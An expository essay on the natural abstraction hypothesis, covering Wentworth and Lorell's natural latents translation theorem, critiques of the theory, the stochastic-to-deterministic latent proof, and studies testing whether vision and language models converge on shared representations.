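Not all redundant information is a natural abstraction, even according to the hypothesis. Any patch of a gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, and therefore also the speed plus twice the temperature, but nobody uses that sum as a concept. The universality hypothesis therefore also requires that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set.

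Information theorists had also tried to define the information that two variables redundantly share about a third, and proved that no measure could have all the properties they wanted. Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that he does not find this work useful because it concerns small systems, for which he does not expect a good definition to exist.

### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

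Jenner and colleagues credited the research with significant conceptual progress but did not accept that the core theory was nearly complete. Wentworth replied in the comments and agreed with more of the critique than he disputed.

Their main objection was that the theorems did not support the most important claims. No theorem showed that learners would find these abstractions, that the abstractions would form a discrete set, or that they would be low-dimensional. Wentworth had once described abstractability as "basically proven", but he admitted that he had been overexcited. He had assumed from his intuitions about physics that there would be few perfectly conserved quantities, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

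The definitions also measure information regardless of how hard it is to use. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, so in information-theoretic terms it contains them, but nobody knows a practical way to extract them with an ordinary computer. Similarly, two minds could have the same information about the world in different forms, with neither able to translate the other's. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues raises the same problem for causal abstraction, since an arbitrarily complex alignment map can extract any information that a layer has not erased.

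Wentworth agreed completely and said that this had been his main project for the past month. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) later gave conditions under which one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of another's. This kind of formal result about translation was missing in 2023, but the function could still be very hard to compute.

Another problem is that the definitions depend on how we divide a system into variables. Suppose two particles stay near each other, either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. We can then infer the sign of one position from the other. But we could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which may be independent. In that case the two variables share no redundant information, even though both descriptions are common in physics.

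Wentworth answered that the world itself provides a preferred division, because influences are local. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five distant patches of space, and that how we describe each patch internally makes no difference. One of the critics remained doubtful, because physicists describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass, and many overlapping local changes can add up to a global one. Wentworth's argument is also harder to apply inside a neural network, where the neurons in a layer often have no meaningful distance from each other.

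The theorems mostly concern infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at moderate distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would destroy any information about it long before that information reached another galaxy. A theory of everyday concepts would also have to explain whether levels of abstraction are separate or continuous. Wentworth agreed with this criticism too. Two months later, he proposed another theorem in *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) as a possibly better foundation than the Telephone Theorem. His later definition of natural latents also has an approximate version, so it does not need an infinite limit.

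The critics were also worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth had described the hypothesis as mainly empirical and developed the theory to test it. In April, September and December 2021 he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but by March 2023 there had been no major ones. He replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said that he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that it was hard to design a test of the remaining details that would measure the right thing.

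Other researchers have since compared trained networks directly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a few studies found more similar representations in more powerful models. But EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes a team that questions what the similarity scores mean. These comparisons are relevant to universality, but they do not test whether the shared representations consist of redundant information.

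Wentworth defended his informal style by arguing that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right form for it. This is reasonable for early work, but it has led to errors. Besides the failed proof about exponential families, there was an incorrect proof sketch for the first theorem in his post on redundant information, and he told the critics that the theorem itself might be false. In the post, he had hoped that a mathematician would clean up the details, but none had.

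In a later review of the critique, a co-author stood by its objections but thought its impact had been limited, partly because people discussed natural abstractions much less by then. Another reviewer added that the theory should draw on learning theory. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, we need to know which abstractions they can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation.

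### Does the convergence come from the world or from the learners?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. In its example, two systems can see a whole grid of 6 by 6 pixels and flip pixels between black and white. The first system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concept "top half" and the second the concept "middle square", even though they have the same world, senses and limits.

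Wentworth replied that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find capable systems with different goals or constraints that did not converge on the same abstractions. The systems must share mostly the same environment, and it has to reward fairly general abilities. Their senses can differ, although convergence may then require greater capability. People cannot see infrared or radio waves but developed concepts of them anyway. He expects narrower systems to use only some of the natural abstractions from the same discrete set.

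He also explained why he expects this. A system could simulate every particle instead of using abstractions, which would be correct but take an enormous amount of computation. Bad abstractions would take much less, but they would lead to wrong predictions. He thinks reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient has to use natural abstractions.

By this standard, the pixel game is not a counterexample, because neither system needs general abilities. One commenter suggested putting both systems on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves and would probably learn the other's concepts. But under Wentworth's condition, someone could explain away any failure to converge by claiming that the systems were not general enough. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to decide how to measure generality before comparing the systems' concepts.

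*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker alternative, based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes partly because both need to swim fast and partly because both inherited a spine. Squid hunt in the same oceans but have no spine, and they look very different. Similarly, learners could form the same abstractions because they share data, pressures and basic design, and could form different ones when any of these changes.

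The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers. They usually label photographs as people would, but a barely visible change can lead them to confidently label an apple as a toaster. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling these classifiers required changes that also made sense to people, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it looked like a snowy mountain. The author concludes that human-like visual concepts depend partly on the learner's design. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that the easily fooled classifiers were less capable, but the difference was hard to detect from their good performance on ordinary photographs.

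A commenter objected that the two hypotheses may be hard to tell apart. All learners are under pressure to predict well and to save time and memory. If these pressures alone are enough to produce the same concepts, then convergence is about as universal as Wentworth claims. If learners also need similar designs or goals, the weaker hypothesis is more accurate. More comparisons between similar networks trained on similar data cannot settle this.

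### What would it mean for interpretability?

On AXRP, Wentworth pointed out that babies can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. A million black or white pixels can form 2^1,000,000 different images, and a concept could include or exclude each one. A learner that considered every such concept equally likely would need a label for practically every image. Babies must therefore start with a much shorter list of candidates. If the list had a million entries, about twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers could identify the right one. Wentworth proposes that babies consider only natural abstractions.

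Interpretability researchers could use the same shortcut. If part of a network represented a natural abstraction, a few inputs that activate it might be enough to identify the concept. Without the restriction to natural abstractions, the same inputs would fit an enormous number of concepts. Researchers would also have reason to doubt a causal hypothesis whose variables did not correspond to anything in the world. But a hypothesis can still put a real concept in the wrong place, as with gender in the verb example, so researchers would still have to test how the network uses it.

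Wentworth thinks that interpretability is mainly about matching structures inside a network to structures in its environment, and that many researchers neglect the structures in the environment. Jenner and colleagues replied that researchers already try to find out what activations mean, and that studying circuits helps. We usually understand a network's inputs, so if we know how the network transforms them, we can test ideas about what the results represent.

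Wentworth countered that a neural network is already a circuit with inputs we understand, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the approach has worked for small, simple circuits, such as edge detectors in vision models, but quickly fails for larger ones. One of the critics agreed about the approach's record so far but was less sure how Wentworth's theory would help in practice.

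Wentworth and his critics also disagreed about whether a theory of abstraction would help alignment in other ways. Wentworth hopes it will make terms such as "agency" and "modularity" easier to define. The critics thought great success unlikely, partly because many of these terms seem more mathematical than "tree" and other physical concepts, but they thought the work might still be worth pursuing. Wentworth considered success more likely but accepted that outsiders had no clear reason to share his confidence.

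He also thinks that a formal account of what it means for an agent to have values needs a theory of abstraction, because people value things like apples and music, not quantum states. The critics found this plausible but were less sure that such a theory was necessary or had to come first. People can do a lot of useful probability theory, for example, without the measure theory that underlies it.

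If the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, a network could predict the world well using concepts that people do not have. Even if the network ran a short algorithm on those concepts, a search for human concepts might find nothing, or succeed only with a map flexible enough to construct the human concepts itself. Researchers would have to work out the network's concepts from scratch or train networks to use human ones. Describing alignment as pointing an AI at the right concept would also be misleading, because the AI might not have that concept.

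Unfamiliar concepts in an AI would not by themselves disprove the hypothesis. Someone who has never seen snow learns the concept quickly once they see it, and people might learn an AI's new concepts in the same way. But Jenner and colleagues note that a larger mind may keep track of more detail than a human brain can handle. Researchers might then be able to locate a concept that detailed and test its effects without ever fully understanding it.

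A concept that almost matches ours could be more dangerous than one that is obviously alien. In the best case, human values are a natural abstraction, and even crude alignment methods might work. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a worse case, in which an AI's concept of goodness agrees with ours in very many situations but differs elsewhere, like the classifier's concept of an apple. Ordinary tests would miss the difference, which would appear only when a powerful system optimised hard for its own concept of goodness.

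## When is one model's concept guaranteed to translate into another's?

Suppose two sensors each report 0 or 1, both values are equally common, and the sensors agree 90 percent of the time. Alice thinks both sensors measure a hidden bit, each with an error rate of about 5 percent. Bob thinks the second sensor copies the first with an error rate of 10 percent. Their models assign the same probability to every pair of readings, so no amount of sensor data can show who is right. But nothing in Bob's model corresponds to Alice's hidden bit.

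Theories can agree on every observation and still posit completely different things behind them, a general problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions under which Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever concepts Bob uses. Such conditions could help us predict which human concepts we can recover from an AI. They might also help scientists choose concepts that will survive in later theories, the way Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

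### Mediation and redundancy

The setup has two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, which we can picture as two regions of the world. Alice and Bob each explain them with a latent, Λ_A or Λ_B, which can be a collection of many variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide what they see into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and make the same predictions about them, and that both latents satisfy a condition called mediation.

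A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, meaning that I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. This quantity is the information X₁ still gives about X₂ once we know Λ. In the approximate version, this information can be as large as some small error ε_med. The condition concerns only probabilities, unlike causal mediation analysis, which involves interventions.

A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either observable alone, so H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) are both zero. In the approximate version, each can be as large as ε_red.

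A latent can satisfy one condition without the other. The unknown bias of a die mediates between two rolls, because once we know the bias, seeing the first roll doesn't help us predict the second. But the bias isn't redundant, because we can't work it out from one roll. The colour of a bike in a photograph is redundant, because we can see it in any small patch of the bike. It doesn't fully mediate between the patches, because they may also share things like lighting.

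A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from any fairly large chunk of the gas. Once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no information about a distant one, because chaotic motion has scrambled everything else.

Suppose, for example, that X₁ and X₂ are two-bit strings. Their first bits are always equal, and their second bits are independent coin flips. The shared first bit is an exact natural latent, because it can be read from either string and the strings are otherwise independent. This is the smallest case of an example in the comments on Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

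### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, this holds because both observables contain Λ′, and Λ must contain any information they share.

The exact case has a short proof. Because Λ′ is redundant, it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Once we fix Λ at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. Since Λ′ is a function of each, it is independent of itself. If Λ′ takes some value with probability p, this independence requires p = p², so p is either 0 or 1. Λ′ is therefore constant once we know Λ.

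For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell use a system of diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof based on entropy. We can start by splitting the uncertainty that remains about Λ′ when we know Λ:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), and therefore at most ε_red. The other term is the information that X₁ gives about Λ′ when we know Λ. It can't be more than the information X₁ gives about X₂ and Λ′ together, which is

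I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(X₁;Λ′|Λ,X₂)

The first part of this is at most ε_med. The second is at most ε_red, because X₂ by itself leaves no more uncertainty than that about Λ′. Adding everything up gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Λ is the bias, the observables are the two batches, and Λ′ is the majority result of the first batch.

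The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch usually has the same majority, but may not if the coin is nearly fair, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. The second batch determines the bias to within about 0.03, and the true bias has a 6 percent chance of being within 0.03 of one half. In that range the first batch's majority is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, which is about one bit of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

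By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority. Someone who knew the bias could then guess the majority correctly at least 94 percent of the time. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, so tracking them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The theorem also covers more than two observables, but its error bound grows with their number. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observables, for example by treating the first 500 of 1,000 die rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

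### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is then redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can have this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, learning it again adds no information about X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too. Alice's latent is therefore redundant, and since it was already required to mediate, it is natural.

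The same argument extends to the approximate case. If Alice wants at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent to remain no matter which latent Bob uses, her latent must satisfy redundancy to within ε.

Alice had no guarantee with the sensors because, although her hidden bit mediates perfectly, either sensor alone leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about it. Bob's model effectively uses the first sensor as the latent, so it leaves the same 0.30 bits.

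The theorem has three corollaries. Every mediator determines any natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A natural latent determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant one. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this may explain why different learners converge. A system with limited capacity should tend to keep the smallest summary that connects its inputs to what it has to predict. A system that has to work when some inputs fail should tend to track redundant information. These are plausible reasons to expect natural latents in trained systems, but the theorem doesn't cover how systems learn.

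The first half of the theorem holds under the weaker assumption that Alice's latent is only redundant; Bob's latent still determines it. So if a person and an AI agree about the patches of a photograph, and the AI's latent explains all the dependence between the patches, that latent must determine the colour of the bike. This is useful because many human concepts are too simple to explain everything that the parts of an object have in common.

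The translation may still be very hard to compute, for instance if Bob's latent is a complete simulation of the world. Wentworth and Lorell say that translation is guaranteed "in principle", and that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

Two models can also share a concept but disagree about the effects of an intervention, because the theorem requires them to agree only about what they observe. Suppose the two sensors always agree. Their shared reading is then a natural latent, and Alice's hidden bit translates perfectly into Bob's first sensor. But if someone forces the first sensor to read 1, Bob expects this to make the second read 1 too, and Alice does not.

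*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* points out that the theorem treats both latents as variables in a single probability distribution, even though each exists only in its own agent's model. This is harmless in the exact case, because Alice's latent is a function of the observables and so has a definite meaning in Bob's model. In the approximate case, there may be several ways to combine the two models. The error bound holds for all of them, because the mediation condition involves only Bob's latent and the observables, and the redundancy condition involves only Alice's latent and the observables. The post also suggests avoiding probabilities altogether by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output.

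### When does a natural latent exist?

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given this shared value. The strings satisfy both requirements, but the sensors don't. A shared value that depends only on the first sensor can't change when only the second one does, and vice versa. All four pairs of readings are possible, so we can get from any pair to any other by changing one sensor at a time. The shared value must therefore be constant, and a constant can't explain why the sensors agree.

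We could still look for a good approximation. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* (2025), works out the errors for two simple latents that are always available. One is a constant, which is perfectly redundant but has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). The other is a copy of one observable, which mediates perfectly but may be hard to work out from the other observable:

| Latent for the two sensors | Mediation error | Uncertainty given X₁ | Uncertainty given X₂ |
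|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Alice's hidden bit | 0 | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |

None of these is close to natural, since one sensor gives only 0.53 bits of information about the other. Harwood reports a numerical search over similar pairs of variables, in which the lowest total error was nearly always that of the constant or the copy, whichever was smaller. So we can't expect a much better latent here.

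Information theorists had studied both halves of the definition long before. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest variable that each of them determines. That variable is the largest exactly redundant latent. In 1975, Aaron Wyner measured the smallest mediator, using the least information about two variables that a latent must contain to make them independent given the latent.

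The mutual information is at least Gács and Körner's quantity and at most Wyner's. For the sensors, Gács and Körner's quantity is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's quantity is 0.87 bits. For the strings, all three are 1 bit. In general, the three are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell do not cite this work, but their exact conditions describe the special case in which the two older quantities are equal.

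Carol's coin shows how difficult the approximate case can be. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information. The majority result is nearly redundant but leaves 2.9 of these bits unexplained, since it is the same for a slightly biased coin as for one that almost always lands heads. The coin's bias explains all the shared information, but we can estimate only its first few digits from one batch.

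Rounding the bias reduces the error in bits but doesn't eliminate it, even though it seems natural to call the bias a concept that both batches reveal. If Carol rounds it coarsely, the batches still share information about where the bias lies within each interval, and if she rounds it finely, estimates from the two batches will often fall in different intervals.

Factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain the correlations between test scores, has a related problem. Its hidden factors are mediators, because the scores are independent given the factors. But *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) emphasises that the values of the factors remain indeterminate even when their number and the rotation of the axes are fixed. Peeters treats this model as a minimal version of more complex generative networks, so those networks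 may have the same problem. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, a factor is not redundant if it can be estimated only roughly from each group of tests, and another model that explains the scores equally well need not contain it.

### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell originally used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that, once we know one observable, the other tells us nothing more about the latent:

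I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

A latent that satisfies this and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent satisfies the stronger condition we have used so far, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced in 2024. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but not the other way round. For example, suppose we attach a random number to the shared bit of the two strings. The number is independent of both strings, so the result is still a stochastic natural latent. But if Alice's latent includes such a number, Bob's latent can't determine hers, because he has no way to know the number.

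A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives a more natural example. Suppose the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goosebumps. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking for goosebumps tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but you still don't know it exactly. The corresponding deterministic latent is whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror. As another comment points out, this works only if nearly the same range gives you goosebumps.

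Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because we only need to find three variables each of which makes the other two independent. However, stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell called an earlier version of their paper mediocre because it relied on stochastic latents and needed an awkward caveat throughout.

They hoped to show that they could switch to deterministic latents without losing any cases. If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the observables must share a value, like the first bit of the strings, and this value is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case was much harder. They offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own in August.

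Their proof relied on replacing the latent with a random draw based on only one of the observables, which perfectly satisfies redundancy for that observable. According to *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), the error for the other observable should grow at most ninefold. Harwood and Gillen found that the argument used an approximation that can fail even when the errors are tiny. Further counterexamples showed that the error could grow by any factor. At one point, Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was over 80 percent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

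The translation theorem still holds, because it starts from the deterministic conditions and so does not depend on this step. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, from October 2025, showed that the step itself also holds under a different measure of error. But it was unclear whether that was the right measure.

Harwood and Gillen could not prove the original conjecture, but they found strong numerical evidence for it. For pairs of binary variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. Variables with three values gave similar results.

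The sensor example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a latent copies the sensors' reading 95 percent of the time when they agree and is set by a coin flip when they disagree. Under the stochastic conditions, its mediation error is 0.08 bits and its two redundancy errors are just under 0.1 bits each, for a total of 0.27 bits. The best simple deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits.

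Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, finally announced a proof in August 2026. It covers any two observables with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the observables such that

H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Γ) ≤ C × [I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)]

where C is the same constant for all observables. The left side is Γ's total error by the deterministic conditions, and the brackets contain Λ's total error by the stochastic ones. Lorell's proof gave a C of 1,771. Within weeks, contributors had reduced it to 698 and then 96, and one of them reported a proof that it must be at least 1.948. Another extension covers more than two observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

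Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. He did not write it out in ordinary prose and had not studied its details carefully. The main risk with such a proof is that the statement it proves differs slightly from the one people intended. However, a reader had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, and later derived that version from Lorell's proof. The result therefore looks reliable, though nobody has yet explained why it is true.

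The theorem's usefulness depends heavily on the size of C. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, because each batch always adds half a bit of information about the bias to what the other reveals. With a C of 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already has a total error of only 3.9 bits. A C of 2 would give a useful bound of 2 bits. For now, the theorem is informative only when the stochastic error is very small compared with the information that the observables share.

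The bound also applies only to the total error. A contributor had hoped to find a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error only a fixed number of times larger. The language model Claude Opus 5 disproved this in a comment, and the contributor agreed. In the counterexample, a stochastic latent copies the first sensor 1 percent of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is 0.005 bits. It mediates very slightly better than a constant, so a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well can't be constant. Any deterministic latent that isn't constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as much. Making the copying rarer can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

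### Do real agents meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables, though they can disagree about everything else. The paper's error bounds allow for imperfect latents but not for different predictions. Small differences in predictions may not matter much. If Alice thinks two sensors always agree and Bob thinks they agree 99.9 percent of the time, Alice's exact natural latent has a redundancy error of only 0.011 bits under Bob's probabilities. But Alice can't calculate this error from her own model. The differences between a person's predictions and a much more capable AI's could be large, since the AI may notice connections the person misses.

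Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way. In the two-string example, suppose Bob puts both first bits in one group and both second bits in another. His groups are independent, so his latent has no correlation to explain and can be a constant. Alice's latent is the shared first bit, which is not a function of a constant. The translation therefore fails, even though they make the same predictions about all four bits and her latent is exactly natural for her division. Wentworth prefers to divide the world by location, which suits a gas, but the right division for a body of text is less clear.

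Finally, Bob's latent has to explain all the dependence between the observables. Any dependence it leaves unexplained counts as ε_med and weakens the bound. For example, a latent that records only whether Carol's coin is "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" leaves 2.9 bits unexplained, so the theorem guarantees very little. An agent's complete set of latents is more likely to meet this condition than any single concept, so a researcher may be able to show that a network's internal variables jointly determine a human concept without knowing which of them to look at.

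## Do trained networks converge on shared abstractions?

The translation theorem gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's, but it doesn't establish whether trained networks meet them. In most experiments on this question, researchers give the same inputs to many networks and compare how the networks arrange them, rather than looking for latents.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

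*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their design or whether they learn from images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, just as networks learn from images and sentences rather than from the world itself.

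To compare two networks, they measured how often both networks place the same inputs close together. For example, we can take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, we find the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision model's activation space, and the ten captions closest to its own caption in a language model's. If three of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the pictures, and it would be about 0.01 for two unrelated models.

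Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with each other. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the highest agreement score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, which means the two shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

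"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

They also proved that certain learners converge in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. The learners are trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The similarity they learn between observations a and b is, up to a constant,

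log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up 10 percent of events, and a pair of nearby events is rain followed by an umbrella 5 percent of the time. That is five times as often as if rain and umbrellas were independent, so their similarity is log 5, whether the network learns from pictures or descriptions.

The proof assumes that pictures and descriptions contain exactly the same information, but real ones do not. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no description fully conveys a solar eclipse and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph.

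### Does the trend survive a correction for chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is that wider layers raise the score expected by chance on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. The other is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from.

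To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and found the best-matching layers again each time. They subtracted the score that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceeded, then rescaled the result so that perfect agreement still scored 1.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

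Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction itself can remove the CKA trend. The best match may come from a layer with a low chance level, while the shuffled scores mostly reflect whichever layer has the highest one. If that highest level grows faster with model size than the real score does, the trend disappears. They measured the trend as a rank correlation with model size, where 1 means that the score always increases:

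| Language models | CKA trend before correction | CKA trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed middle or final layers, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results are weak evidence either way, because each family has only three sizes.

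Their results also cast doubt on the nearest-neighbour trend. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, this trend was 0.84 with the usual preprocessing, which clips unusually large activations, and −0.92 without clipping. Because a routine preprocessing choice can reverse the trend, it is not yet good evidence about what larger models learn.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate agreement about neighbours from agreement about distances. As a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The trees of vision and language models overlapped more as the models grew, even after the correction for chance. But the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88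 percent of those the trees shared, so the overlap adds little evidence of global agreement.

You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different distances. With a rule that removes about 60 percent of the credit for a 10 percent difference in distance, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its original value. Stricter rules also flattened the trend with model size.

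### Larger collections of pictures

The strongest evidence against convergence comes from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026). With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car simply because there is nothing closer. With millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models choose different neighbours even though both choices are sensible.

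Koepke and colleagues compared a vision model, DINOv2, with a language model, OpenLLaMA, using collections of different sizes. With 1,024 pictures, the models shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, they shared 0.8 percent, which is far above chance but still very little agreement. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35 and 62 percent, so the large collections are not simply too hard for the measure.

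Shi and colleagues emphasise that the score between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1 percent of its size. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than ten out of 1,024, so the two scores measure different things. In their own experiments, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14 percent between vision models, and by less than 1 percent between copies of the same language model trained from different random seeds.

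The two groups' measurements are therefore compatible. The representations in vision and language models match on broad categories but not on fine details, and Koepke and colleagues argue that full convergence would require a match on both.

They also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision models. They measured the ability of 55 language models, including recent ones, with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Agreement levelled off for the recent models, and the trend from the 2024 paper predicted their agreement scores less accurately than guessing the average of those scores. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by next-word prediction or a test of common sense. They did not scale up the vision models at the same time, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

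Short captions leave out a lot, so Koepke and colleagues also tried descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. That agreement was still only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models, on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances. Missing information in the captions therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

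This is a more serious problem for the Platonic representation hypothesis than for Wentworth's. He expects learners to share small summaries, not every detail of how they arrange their inputs. Two networks could share the concept "car" and still disagree about which cars are most alike. But agreement on broad categories is weak evidence for his hypothesis, because people usually choose what to photograph and how to caption it.

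### What similar geometry can show

If the distances between the activations for every pair of inputs are exactly the same in two networks, a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift, turns one set of activations into the other. Any feature with a direction in one network then has a direction in the other. But the distances aren't enough to determine which directions the networks use as variables.

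Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers with activations (x₁, x₂), but one outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. Every similarity measure gives these layers a perfect score. But if we change x₁, only the first network's output changes. The two networks have the same variables but use them differently, which we can discover only by intervening.

Two networks can also have different activations even though they compute the same function. Suppose a network's activations on three inputs, A, B and C, are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The nearest neighbour of A is B. If we double the first activation and halve the weights applied to it, the network gives the same outputs, but A's nearest neighbour is now C.

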